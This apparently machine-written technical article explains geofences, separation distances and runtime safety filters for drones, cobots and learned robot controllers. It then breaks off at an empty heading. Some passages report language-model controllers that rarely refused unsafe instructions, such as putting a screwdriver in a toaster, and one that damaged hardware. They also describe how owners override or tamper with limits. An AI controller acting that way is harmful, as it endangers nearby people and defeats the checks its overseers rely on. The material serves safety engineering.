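# Spatial limits on drones, robots and driverless cars, and how they are circumvented

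## What a spatial limit on a machine is and how it can fail

A spatial limit is a rule, in software or hardware, on where a machine may be or how close it may get to something. Drone makers use them to keep drones away from airports and prisons, factories use them to keep robot arms away from workers, and driverless taxi companies use them to keep cars inside the area they serve. The best-known form is the geofence, a boundary on a map that the machine checks its measured position against.

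Most of the evidence on how well these limits work comes from camera drones, cobots and driverless cars. A camera drone is a small aircraft with several rotors that a person usually steers with a handheld controller. A cobot is an industrial robot that shares a workspace with people, without a full fence. A driverless car carries passengers or goods on public roads with nobody at the wheel. In each case, the operator is the person or company that uses the machine and is legally responsible for where it goes.

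"Cobot" is a trade word, and the current international safety standard for robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, avoids it. Packaging News' *What's in a name* reports that the standard uses "collaborative" only to describe the application. An engineer interviewed by Manufacturing Dive called this an overdue correction, because the risk depends on the tool, the layout and the worker's distance as well as on the arm. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, similarly notes in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that a robot that lifts only three kilograms can still do very dangerous work.

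Some of these machines are embodied agents. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "embodied AI" for autonomous agents that perceive, reason, plan and interact with the physical world, including driverless cars and collaborative robots. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) extends the term to agents in simulated environments. A driverless car clearly fits both definitions, but a camera drone flown manually by a pilot hardly fits either.

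A learned controller, which roboticists call a policy, often chooses an embodied agent's movements. It is software trained on data or by trial and error. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of a policy as a function F: O × S → A⁺ × S. The function takes an observation (from O) and whatever the controller has stored so far (from S), and returns a sequence of one or more actions (from A) and an updated store. Nothing in the formula marks any place as forbidden. The controller keeps the machine out of a place only if training or an instruction has shaped F that way, or if something outside F intervenes.

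### Five steps from map to permission

A spatial limit in software depends on five things: a map or rule, a measurement of position, a comparison of the two, an action, and someone with authority to lift the limit. All five are involved when a drone flies towards an airport.

A spatial limit usually starts with a map. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes a database of restricted areas that holds their coordinates and sometimes further conditions, such as permitted hours or a maximum height. In Europe each state draws its own zones. *Geo-Zones*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives the surroundings of airports as an example of a restricted zone, where a pilot needs authorisation before flying. The boundary of such a zone is a keep-out fence, while the boundary of a driverless taxi's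 service area is a keep-in fence. A cobot may need no map, because its limit is a distance from a person and the forbidden region moves with that person.

The drone then measures its position, normally from satellite signals that give latitude, longitude and altitude. A cobot relies on sensors in its joints and on scanners or cameras that detect people nearby.

To check whether a drone is inside a circular zone, the software computes the drone's distance from the centre and compares it with the radius. For a zone with corners, it extends a line from the drone in one direction and counts how many edges of the boundary the line crosses; an odd number means that the drone is inside. The circle takes less computation but fits real sites badly, and a poorly fitted boundary can keep drones out of places where they may lawfully fly or let them into places where they may not. On a small quadcopter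 that Vagal and colleagues built, the check took about 0.27 seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about four metres.

How a machine responds to a limit depends on the maker and the year. In 2015, drones from the Chinese maker DJI warned the pilot through an app and then would not enter restricted airspace, according to *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015). Vagal and colleagues note that the drones could not take off inside it either. Such an area is a blocking zone, which the machine stays out of unless someone unlocks it. Since 13 January 2025, DJI's app has instead shown US pilots a warning zone, which triggers a message that the operator can dismiss. The app no longer stops them from flying in, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. A cobot with speed and separation monitoring slows or stops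 as a person approaches, and some drones land at once or cut their rotors.

Finally, a pilot may have a good reason to fly in a restricted area, such as inspecting an airline's aircraft for the airline. An override lets the pilot lift the limit by a route that the maker or regulator provides. Under DJI's blocking zones, US pilots needed permission from both the company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. DJI acknowledged in January 2025 that a pilot could get instant FAA approval and still have to wait while the company reviewed an unlocking request by hand. With DJI's warning zones, the pilot is responsible for obtaining the FAA's authorisation and needs no permission from DJI.

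### Warnings, blocks and fences

*Aerospace series* (2026), part 3 of the drone standard EN 4709 from the European Committee for Standardization, defines geo-awareness as a function that alerts the remote pilot to a possible breach. It reserves "geofencing" for a function that changes the aircraft's path without any action by the pilot. Manufacturers must demonstrate geo-awareness, but geofencing is optional. Everyday usage is looser, and EASA's own guide treats the two words as synonyms, so a drone described as having geofencing may only warn its pilot.

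Physical barriers work differently from both. OSHA's manual notes that employers typically separate conventional industrial robots from workers with machine guarding. A fixed fence requires no measurement or comparison, so errors about where someone is cannot make it fail. An interlocked gate, which stops the robot when somebody opens it, lies in between because it depends on a switch. The contents of BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the ISO standard, list fixed guards, interlocked guards and protective devices separately. Software limits matter most where a barrier is impossible, as in the air over a power station, or unwelcome, as around a cobot, whose purpose a full fence would defeat.

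Some limits exist only in law. In 2026 the FAA proposed restrictions over critical sites, generally from the ground up to 400 feet and within the site's property lines. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) compares them to a "virtual no trespassing sign". The comparison is apt because such a restriction does not stop a drone whose software has never received it.

### Inside the controller or outside it

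Spatial limits also differ in where the rule is implemented. A developer can build it into the controller, by training or instructing the controller to avoid a place, or can add a safety filter, a separate component that checks the controller's commands and replaces those that would break a limit. Aircraft engineers call the wider idea run-time assurance. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes run-time assurance as a module that engineers add to the normal flight controller and that intervenes only when necessary.

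*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a flight test of such a filter on an F-16 jet. The pilot first flew straight at a geofence. As the jet approached, the filter gradually took control from the pilot and turned it parallel to the boundary. The test team then told the pilot to force the jet across. For about 25 seconds the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side, but the filter substituted much smaller ones and the jet stayed in its permitted airspace. The filter did not depend on why the pilot was steering that way, which is the main attraction of putting one around a learned controller.

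The framework that Leet and colleagues built for robot laboratories passes each action through a series of "guards", which can alter the action or reject it and abort the trial. One common guard trims commands to fit the robot's operating limits, and another caps how far the robot can move in a single action. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which a controller based on the language model GPT-6 Astra made several unsafe movements, damaged the hardware and eventually forced the tests to stop.

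However, a filter enforces only the rule written into it, so a robot could start a fire even if every movement stayed within the permitted range. Leet and colleagues had six language models control a pair of robot arms, with a guard keeping commands within operating limits, and gave them unsafe instructions 20 times each. Two of the instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner and to put a screwdriver into a toaster. No model refused either one more than 5% of the time.

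### Seven ways for a limit to fail

The zone may be missing or out of date. *Aerospace series* assumes that a drone's zone data need no update during a flight. If the authorities close the airspace over a wildfire ten minutes after take-off, a drone built on that assumption will give no warning. EASA leaves it to the operator to keep the data current between flights.

The machine's position may be wrong or unavailable. *How to use the Geoawareness feature in FreeFlight 7?*, a support page from the drone maker Parrot, warns that the function stops working if the satellite receiver or the magnetometer (the drone's compass) is unavailable. It adds that the drone measures altitude from its take-off point, not from the ground below. A pilot who launches from a hilltop and flies over a valley 60 metres lower can read 40 metres on the screen while the drone is 100 metres above the ground. *Aerospace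 series* permits the same approximation if the manufacturer explains it. The standard sets no reliability or availability requirement for geo-awareness, although the pilot must receive a warning when the function degrades.

The machine may not stop in time. When a test under that standard involves a pilot's response, it must normally allow at least three seconds between the alert and the pilot's first action. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in those three seconds, and then needs more distance to brake.

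An override may be too easy to get. Leswing reported that in 2015 an operator could unlock a DJI drone in some restricted areas by registering a phone number and a credit card. This identifies the operator, which may help the police afterwards, but it doesn't show that the operator has a legitimate reason to fly there. Strict limits can also hinder legitimate users, such as public safety agencies. Colorado's *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* offers these agencies a model letter for asking DJI to unlock their own drones.

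The owner may tamper with the limit, which means removing or defeating it by a method the maker does not provide. Altering a drone's software so that it no longer uses the map is tampering. Switching geofencing off in a menu is an override, because the maker supplied the menu. The distinction depends on the method, not on the pilot's honesty or permission. Someone who lies on an unlocking form has obtained an override, while someone who alters the software has tampered even if the regulator gave full permission.

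The operator may use a machine that never had the limit. In 2015 the small drone maker Hexo supported geofencing in principle but had not fully implemented it. Vagal and colleagues built their quadcopter from parts costing under $500, with open-source flight software, and it had a geofence because they programmed one. A Senate bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the US stalled in 2015, and DJI pointed out ten years later that US regulators had still not made it mandatory.

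Finally, a learned controller may misread the rule. Li and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that mistakes a stop sign for something else because someone has slightly altered its camera input. The sign is in place and the brakes work, but the perception error affects the car's plan and then its movement.

Some of these failures are malfunctions, in which the limit fails without anyone trying to defeat it. Others are circumvention, in which someone gets past a limit that would otherwise have worked. Several of them can happen either way.

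| Failure | Step affected | Malfunction or circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Zone missing or out of date | Map | Malfunction; circumvention if the operator skips an update on purpose |
| Position wrong | Measurement | Malfunction; circumvention if someone jams or fakes the signal |
| Machine stops too late | Action | Malfunction |
| Override too easy | Authority | Circumvention, by a permitted route |
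| Tampering | Any of the first four | Circumvention |
| Machine without the limit | All five absent | Circumvention if the operator chose it for that reason |
| Learned controller misreads the rule | Map or comparison | Malfunction; circumvention if an outsider causes the error |

Engineers tend to write about malfunctions. Vagal and colleagues list imprecise zones, failed satellite sensors, bad weather and faulty actuators as things that can lead a drone into restricted airspace, all of which can happen to a pilot who is trying to obey the limit.

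Most of the drone evidence, on the other hand, concerns human pilots, so its relevance to learned controllers has to be argued case by case. Evidence about faults in the map or the measurement applies almost unchanged, because an outdated zone file causes the same errors whether a person or a program is steering. Evidence about warnings applies poorly, because a warning zone works, if it works, by making a person fear a fine or a collision. For a learned controller, the warning is one more input, and training determines how much weight it gets. Evidence about overrides and tampering still applies to the machine's owners, who may want it to go where it should not, even when a program is steering. We can infer very little from it about whether a learned controller would find such workarounds without a person's help.

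## How far from a boundary a machine must begin to stop

A machine that starts to brake when it reaches a boundary will stop past it, because it keeps moving while it is detecting the boundary and braking. Engineers therefore make it react some distance before the boundary. They calculate that distance from speeds, delays, braking and measurement errors. The reason the machine is heading for the boundary does not affect the calculation, whether a pilot has misread a map or a learned controller has misread an instruction.

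### The separation distance for a cobot

The formula for a cobot's speed and separation monitoring comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification that engineers usually call ISO/TS 15066. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

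S is the protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to react if it is to stop before touching the person. S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves before its brakes act, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the possible error in the robot's.

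If the reaction time is T_r, the stopping time is T_s, the person's speed is v_h and the robot's speed is v_r, then S_h = v_h × (T_r + T_s) and S_r = v_r × T_r. If the robot brakes steadily, its average speed while stopping is half its starting speed, so S_s = ½ × v_r × T_s.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The table compares reaction times of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds.

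| Term | Calculation | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 × (reaction + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, S_r | 1.0 × reaction | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Braking distance, S_s | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion distance, C | Allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position errors, Z_d + Z_r | Allowance | 0.11 m | 0.11 m |
| Total, S | | 1.20 m | 1.72 m |

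The slower reaction adds 52 centimetres, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second during the extra 0.2 seconds. Halving the robot's speed, with the same braking strength, reduces the distance it needs to 0.80 metres with the faster reaction and 1.22 metres with the slower one. A robot moving slowly can therefore need as much room as a faster one if its sensor is slower.

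More than half of the 1.20 metres is distance the person walks towards the robot. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) explains that a system that does not measure the person's speed assumes 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2.0 metres per second closer in. These speeds are conventions, and people can move faster. For someone running at 3 metres per second, the required distance in the first case would be 1.76 metres, so a robot that began to react at 1.20 metres would still be moving when the runner reached it.

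A factory can calculate S once from worst-case values and use it as a fixed distance. The specification also allows the system to recalculate S continuously from the current speeds of the person and the robot, so the distance shrinks when either of them slows down.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-2:2025, includes most of the requirements of the 2016 specification, which is no longer the main document. The separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, so an installation has to follow it to conform. The limits on how hard a robot may touch someone are in Annex M, which is only informative. Bricher and Müller still used the six-term sum from the 2016 specification in November 2025, nine months after the new standard came out.

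The new standard gained legal weight in Europe on 7 September 2026, when the EU published references to both of its parts in the Official Journal, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A machine that follows a standard listed there is presumed to meet the EU safety requirements that the standard covers.

### What the distance costs

A longer separation distance takes up more floor space. For an arm that reaches 0.8 metres from its base, the circle people must stay out of while it runs at full speed covers about 12.6 square metres with the 1.20-metre distance and about 20 with the 1.72-metre distance. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that factories usually have no hard border between a walkway and a robot's workspace. The monitored area can therefore extend into the walkway, where passers-by slow the robot down.

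Driverless carts that deliver parts have the same effect, because laser scanners, cameras and pressure-sensitive floors generally cannot tell a cart from a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose classifying whatever approaches and using a shorter distance for carts, since hitting a cart costs only money.

Weight alone would not reliably distinguish a worker from a cart. The researchers estimated that a worker puts between 25 and 60 kilograms on each foot, while a standard cart puts between 50 and 200 kilograms on each wheel. They chose thermal cameras instead, which detected a person up to four metres away, although clothes and helmets weaken the signal. Mistaking a person for a cart removes part of that person's safety margin, while the opposite error delays work by a few seconds.

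Continuously adjusting the distance recovers some of the lost time. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Scalera and colleagues in which safety zones around the robot and the worker changed size with their speeds. The workers and the robot finished a sorting task 10% faster.

Many factories avoid the problem with power and force limiting, which lets a robot touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. The robot then needs no empty circle around it and usually no fence. IBF Solutions reports that this method has in recent years become much more important in practice.

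The limits are different for contact that pushes a body part aside and contact that traps it, because someone whose hand is trapped cannot pull away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece, while force limits usually matter for broad or padded surfaces. A cobot arm fitted with a sharp tool can therefore meet the force limits and still be unsafe to touch.

Power and force limiting also reduces output. According to Bricher and Müller, companies often run the robot everywhere at the lowest speed that any part of the workspace requires, even when nobody is near. They add that most heavy industrial robots lack force-limiting sensors, so these robots can work close to people only if separation monitoring is combined with force limiting. The robot then runs fast while people are far away and slows to a safe contact speed as they approach.

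### Tests of separation monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested separation monitoring while the ISO equation was still a proposal. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people and other moving objects in the robot's workspace. The software combined these measurements with the robot's own reported position and velocity to calculate the safe distance, then commanded the robot to stop or restart. The accuracy of the calculation therefore depended partly on the accuracy of the robot's report.

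Scanners also have blind spots. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, adapted a tracker with several laser scanners to the NIST safety system and added a check for places hidden from the scanners. The separation formula needs such a check because Z_d allows for error in a person's measured position, and a person standing behind a pallet may not have one.

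*Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposed a way to score these systems on both safety and lost productivity. The method draws a bounding region around the robot and each obstacle and accounts for sensor noise. If the regions collide during a test, it reports the severity as the percentage of volume penetrated. This percentage shows how badly the separation failed, but an injury would also depend on the robot's speed and the part of the body it hit.

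Factories also need a way to check the distance on an installed robot. RIA, a US robotics trade association, has worked on a technical report with test methods for this. The planned report covers how and under what conditions to measure the speeds and positions of robots, workpieces and obstacles.

In a test, Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and neural networks to locate a person, or individual body parts, near a KUKA robot arm doing a screwing task. When the person came too close, the robot slowed to a speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits for the body part at risk. The robot finished its work cycle up to 15% faster than with conventional safety equipment.

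To measure the reaction time, the researchers had the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the robot took to reach its reduced speed. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of its processing steps twice. They repeated the measurement for 300 seconds with each network and used the longest delay as the reaction time.

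The longest delay in five minutes may not be the longest possible. Bricher and Müller acknowledge that industrial safety standards require validated worst-case times that allow for hardware faults and communication delays. They describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system, and they tested it with few people, tasks and repetitions. They also left out the braking term S_s because their robot is meant to slow down rather than stop. In the worked example, that term accounts for 0.15 of the 1.20 metres.

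The comparison also covered the networks' accuracy and robustness, which matter as much as speed for learned perception. If a network takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, the robot in the worked example needs another 52 centimetres, which an engineer can add to the allowance. But no fixed allowance makes up for a network that fails to recognise a person, because the robot then has nothing to react to.

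### Nested volumes around a drone

A drone moves faster than a cobot and takes longer to stop. Its stopping distance is v × t + v² / 2a, where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is its braking rate. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 15 metres before braking and 28 metres while braking, for a total of 43 metres, plus any position error.

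The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it is 7 metres at half the speed and about 112 metres at twice the speed. The reaction distance depends on who or what reacts. If the software only warns a pilot, who then takes the three seconds that the European geo-awareness standard normally allows for in tests, the total rises from 43 to 73 metres.

If a drone stops responding to commands, the only remaining option may be to cut power to its motors. It then keeps moving forwards as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 100 metres takes √(2 × 100 / 9.81), or about 4.5 seconds, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 68 metres along the ground in that time. Drag shortens this distance in still air, but a tailwind can lengthen it.

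European regulators build these distances into flight planning through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator plans the normal flight inside an inner volume. A contingency volume surrounds it, giving the pilot or software room to bring a straying drone back under control. The outermost area is a ground risk buffer, where the drone may come down if they fail. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, lists the SORA guidelines among the documents that treat geofencing as fundamental to reducing drone risk.

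In the example above, the contingency volume must be at least 43 metres wide. If braking fails and the drone reaches the volume's outer edge at full speed, the ground risk buffer must add another 68 metres. The edge of normal flight is then 111 metres from the nearest place the drone must not reach, before any allowance for position error.

These margins can take up most of a small site. In a square field 300 metres on each side, the drone could fly normally only in a central square 78 metres on each side, or about 7% of the field. At 5 metres per second and a height of 30 metres, the margins shrink to about 20 metres and the drone could use about three-quarters of the field. Flying lower and slower is therefore an easy way to get more room, if the job allows it.

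A common rule of thumb sets the buffer's width equal to the drone's flying height. In the first example, this gives 100 metres, more than the 68 metres needed. The buffer can be too narrow when a drone flies fast and low. A drone that loses power at 15 metres per second and a height of 20 metres travels about 30 metres horizontally before it hits the ground. At that speed, the buffer is too narrow at heights below about 46 metres.

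Some geofences have had no stopping margin. In *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* (2016), Stevens and Atkins reported that the geofence in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight program, acted only after the drone had crossed the boundary. Users had to draw the fence further in to allow for momentum; otherwise, the drone in their example would end up 43 metres outside. DJI's software stopped the drone before it reached the boundary.

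ArduPilot users could set a multi-rotor drone to return to its launch point after crossing a fence, but the pilot could override the return. The software then added another fence 20 metres further out, and did so again each time the pilot overrode it. It started a landing once the drone was 100 metres beyond the original fence. A planner who wanted a firm limit therefore had to measure from that 100-metre point rather than from the fence on the map.

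Stevens and Atkins simulated a separate geofence with three modes. One removed only the part of the pilot's command that would take the drone over the boundary. Another sent the drone back to its launch point, and the third moved it a short distance inside the fence. The first mode interferes least, but a pilot who does not realise that the geofence is active may think the drone has stopped responding and push the controls harder. Their design had no automatic landing and no way to cut the power, so it could not stop a drone that ignored the geofence's commands.

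### NASA's independent geofence

Drones sometimes stop responding to commands. Dill and colleagues cite an unmanned US Navy helicopter, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, that did so during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington. A geofence that shares the autopilot's processor and sensors can fail along with the autopilot. NASA therefore built Safeguard, a separate unit that uses its own equipment to monitor a drone's position and can send a signal to end the flight.

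Safeguard uses three boundaries. The hard boundary is the limit the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies inside it at a distance ε, which is the furthest the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary lies further in still, and its distance depends on ε multiplied by an adjustable factor ρ greater than 1. Safeguard recalculates ε during the flight, so both distances grow as the drone speeds up.

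When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot or pilot to turn back. If the drone continues to the terminate boundary, Safeguard signals a separate mechanism, which may cut the motors or open a parachute. This second signal bypasses the autopilot, so even if the autopilot used a learned controller that went wrong in a way nobody foresaw, the drone would still come down inside the hard boundary as long as ε was correct.

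The choice of ρ determines whether the autopilot has enough room to turn back. In the example of a drone flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres, ε is about 68 metres. The warning boundary is ρ × ε from the hard boundary, so if ρ is 1.5, the drone receives its warning 102 metres from the hard boundary. That leaves 34 metres before the terminate boundary, but the drone needs 43 metres to stop, so Safeguard would end the flight even if the drone were already braking as hard as it could. A ρ of about 1.64 would leave just enough room. At a height of 30 metres, ρ would need to be about 2.2, because a shorter fall reduces ε while the stopping distance stays the same.

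*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes flight tests with an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. In one series, the Safeguard system recorded its signals but had no control over the drone, which repeatedly crossed the boundary of a rectangular area. Young and colleagues found no false alarms or missed detections. The warnings came at different distances from the boundary depending on the drone's speed, as intended.

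In another series of tests, Safeguard had control of the drone. The drone flew along a street at 8 metres per second and a height of 30 metres, on a 200-metre route that led into a forbidden zone over a road junction. When the warning signal came, the drone stopped and backed away. It tried twice more to resume its route, each time approaching more slowly and getting closer to the zone before backing away. For the next test, the team made the autopilot ignore all commands, including the warning. The drone carried on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard made it land before it could enter the zone.

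Young and colleagues often landed the aircraft instead of cutting its power, to avoid wrecking it. The tests therefore showed that Safeguard gave its signals at the right time, but provided less evidence of how far a drone flies after losing power. In the street test, that distance would be about 20 metres without drag. NASA later deliberately ended the flights of two multi-rotor drones to collect data on the fall. Young and colleagues left wind and a wider range of aircraft to later work. One remedy they considered for wind was to assume it would be stronger than forecast and ban take-off above a certain wind speed.

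Safeguard's software also has to decide correctly whether a point lies inside a boundary. Dill and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify many of the functions that make this decision. The proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them, so the team also tested the code on 500 shapes with 200 points each. Where the code disagreed with the exact calculation, they checked that the point was very close to an edge. A small margin for position error can allow for such mistakes.

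Accurate positions are harder to guarantee, especially near buildings, which can block or reflect satellite signals. The prototype could use a second positioning system with its own transmitters on the ground, and the team flew near buildings to test it with poor satellite reception. An operator has to install the transmitters first, which is practical at a fixed site but not for an unplanned flight over a city.

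Weight also limits Safeguard's use. Young and colleagues expected that a rugged version could weigh about eight ounces (227 grams). A delivery drone could carry that easily, but it would nearly double the weight of a camera drone in the popular class below 250 grams.

NASA has since tested systems that detect and respond to several kinds of hazard in flight, and Ancel (2024) reports more than 100 such flight experiments. In the first stage, the system assessed hazards on board and generated evasive manoeuvres, which the aircraft recorded but did not carry out. These flights could test whether the system chose a sensible response, but not whether the aircraft would complete it in time. The F-16 tests published in 2026 did measure a physical response, but in a piloted jet.

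### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power works well for an industrial arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes engage and hold it in place. But a humanoid robot standing on two legs has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls over if its motors lose power.

The robot falls quickly once its power goes off. If it behaves like a stiff rod pivoting at the feet, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a 2-degree lean grows to about 20 degrees in just over a second. A robot 1.7 metres tall can then land on someone up to 1.7 metres away. If its joints go limp, it may crumple and land closer to its feet, but people nearby cannot count on that.

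A cut-off therefore moves the danger without removing it, as it does for a drone. A drone's operator can often keep the ground below clear for the few seconds of a fall, but a humanoid that works beside people has no such clear area, and giving it one would remove much of its advantage over a robot behind a fence.

The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot keeps its power and takes a step or two to reach a stable position. This takes longer than braking an arm. Replacing the cobot in the worked example with a humanoid that walks at 1.0 metre per second and needs one second to reach a stable stand would raise the separation distance from 1.20 to 2.67 metres. Kneeling or sitting would leave the humanoid safer once the power was off, but would take even longer.

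A humanoid's balance controller, which may itself be learned, must also keep working throughout a controlled stop. Safeguard, by contrast, can cut the power even if the autopilot is faulty. A separate monitor can still detect that a person is too close to the humanoid, but it cannot by itself make the robot safe if the balance controller has failed.

ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, as well as places open to the public. A reader commenting on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) takes this to mean that the standard can cover a factory humanoid's work with its arms but not its walking. On that reading, a manufacturer could follow the standard's separation formula, but the standard would still set no requirement for how the robot should stop without falling.

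A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. It was still being drafted in 2025.

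## What can be proved about a safety filter around a learned controller

Engineers cannot check a learned controller's behaviour in every situation. They can leave the controller unverified and instead prove something about a separate component, as NASA did with Safeguard. Here that component is a small safety filter between the controller and the motors.

Such a proof usually shows that if the machine starts in a safe state and certain assumptions hold, it will stay in safe states whatever the controller commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to redo it when they change the controller.

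*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures how close the machine is to danger, a fallback that can keep it safe, and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback acts. Simplex designs, shields and control barrier functions differ mainly in that mechanism.

### Switching to a backup controller

The simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller with a simpler backup. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the backup in time for the backup to prevent a violation. Engineers certify both the decision module and the backup in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), which put the design's age at about 20 years.

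The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

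The decision module has to check whether the backup could still succeed. Engineers can work out the full set of safe states beforehand, which makes the check quick but is often impossible for a complicated machine. Alternatively, the module can repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state during operation, as Auto GCAS does. Hobbs and colleagues note that this simulation becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre takes. The manoeuvre must also end in a state the machine can maintain. A car or a multi-rotor drone can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle.

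Designs also differ in whether and when the main controller gets control back. In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can return control to a neural network and retrain the network during operation. Returning control too soon can make the machine chatter, switching rapidly between a controller that heads for the limit and a backup that pulls away.

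The backup itself may be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Shields for learning by trial and error

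Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a numerical reward. A developer can subtract reward when the machine crosses a limit, but the machine may have to cross it many times before it learns not to, and even then the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit. A shield instead blocks unsafe actions, both during training and in use.

A shield works on a simplified model with a finite number of states. Suppose a cart moves along a row of squares towards a forbidden one. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one square per step, and then it moves forward by the new speed. With five free squares ahead and a speed of two, it could speed up to three and still have two free squares left. But even if it then braked as hard as it could, to two and then to one, it would move three more squares and land on the forbidden one. The shield therefore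 blocks the acceleration, two steps before the cart would reach the forbidden square.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields from safety filters that work directly on continuous positions and speeds, and proves that such a filter need not make the controller worse at its task. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which lets every safe action through unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. A controller trained with this filter never leaves the safe states, and it can eventually earn as much reward as the best controller that respects the limit. The theorem assumes that training starts in a safe state, that the environment follows the same rules throughout, and that a perfect filter exists.

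The result applies to the controller and the filter together. During training with the filter, a command to drive into a wall has the same effect as the safe command that replaces it, so the controller may never learn to avoid the unsafe command. If the owner later removes the filter, the robot may drive into the wall. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that controllers trained and used with the same filter learn to avoid triggering unnecessary interventions. But training discourages an intervention only if it reduces the reward, so this training offers little protection against tampering.

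### The barrier condition

A control barrier function adjusts commands gradually instead of switching controllers. It assigns the machine's state a number h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The rate of change of h must be at least −α times h, where α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the boundary quickly while h is large, but it must slow its approach as h shrinks, and h may not fall at all once it reaches zero. Therefore h(t) is at least h(0) × e^(−αt). If h starts at 1 metre and α is 1 per second, h is at least about 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three.

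*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general theorem, in which any suitable increasing function of h can replace αh. It also gives a partial converse. If some controller can keep the machine inside a closed and bounded safe region with a smooth enough boundary, then h satisfies a condition of this kind, so the condition is no stricter than it has to be.

When the learned controller's command breaks the barrier condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states this in the usual way, as minimising ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the barrier condition, where u_nom is the controller's command and u is the command that reaches the motors.

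### A robot approaching a wall

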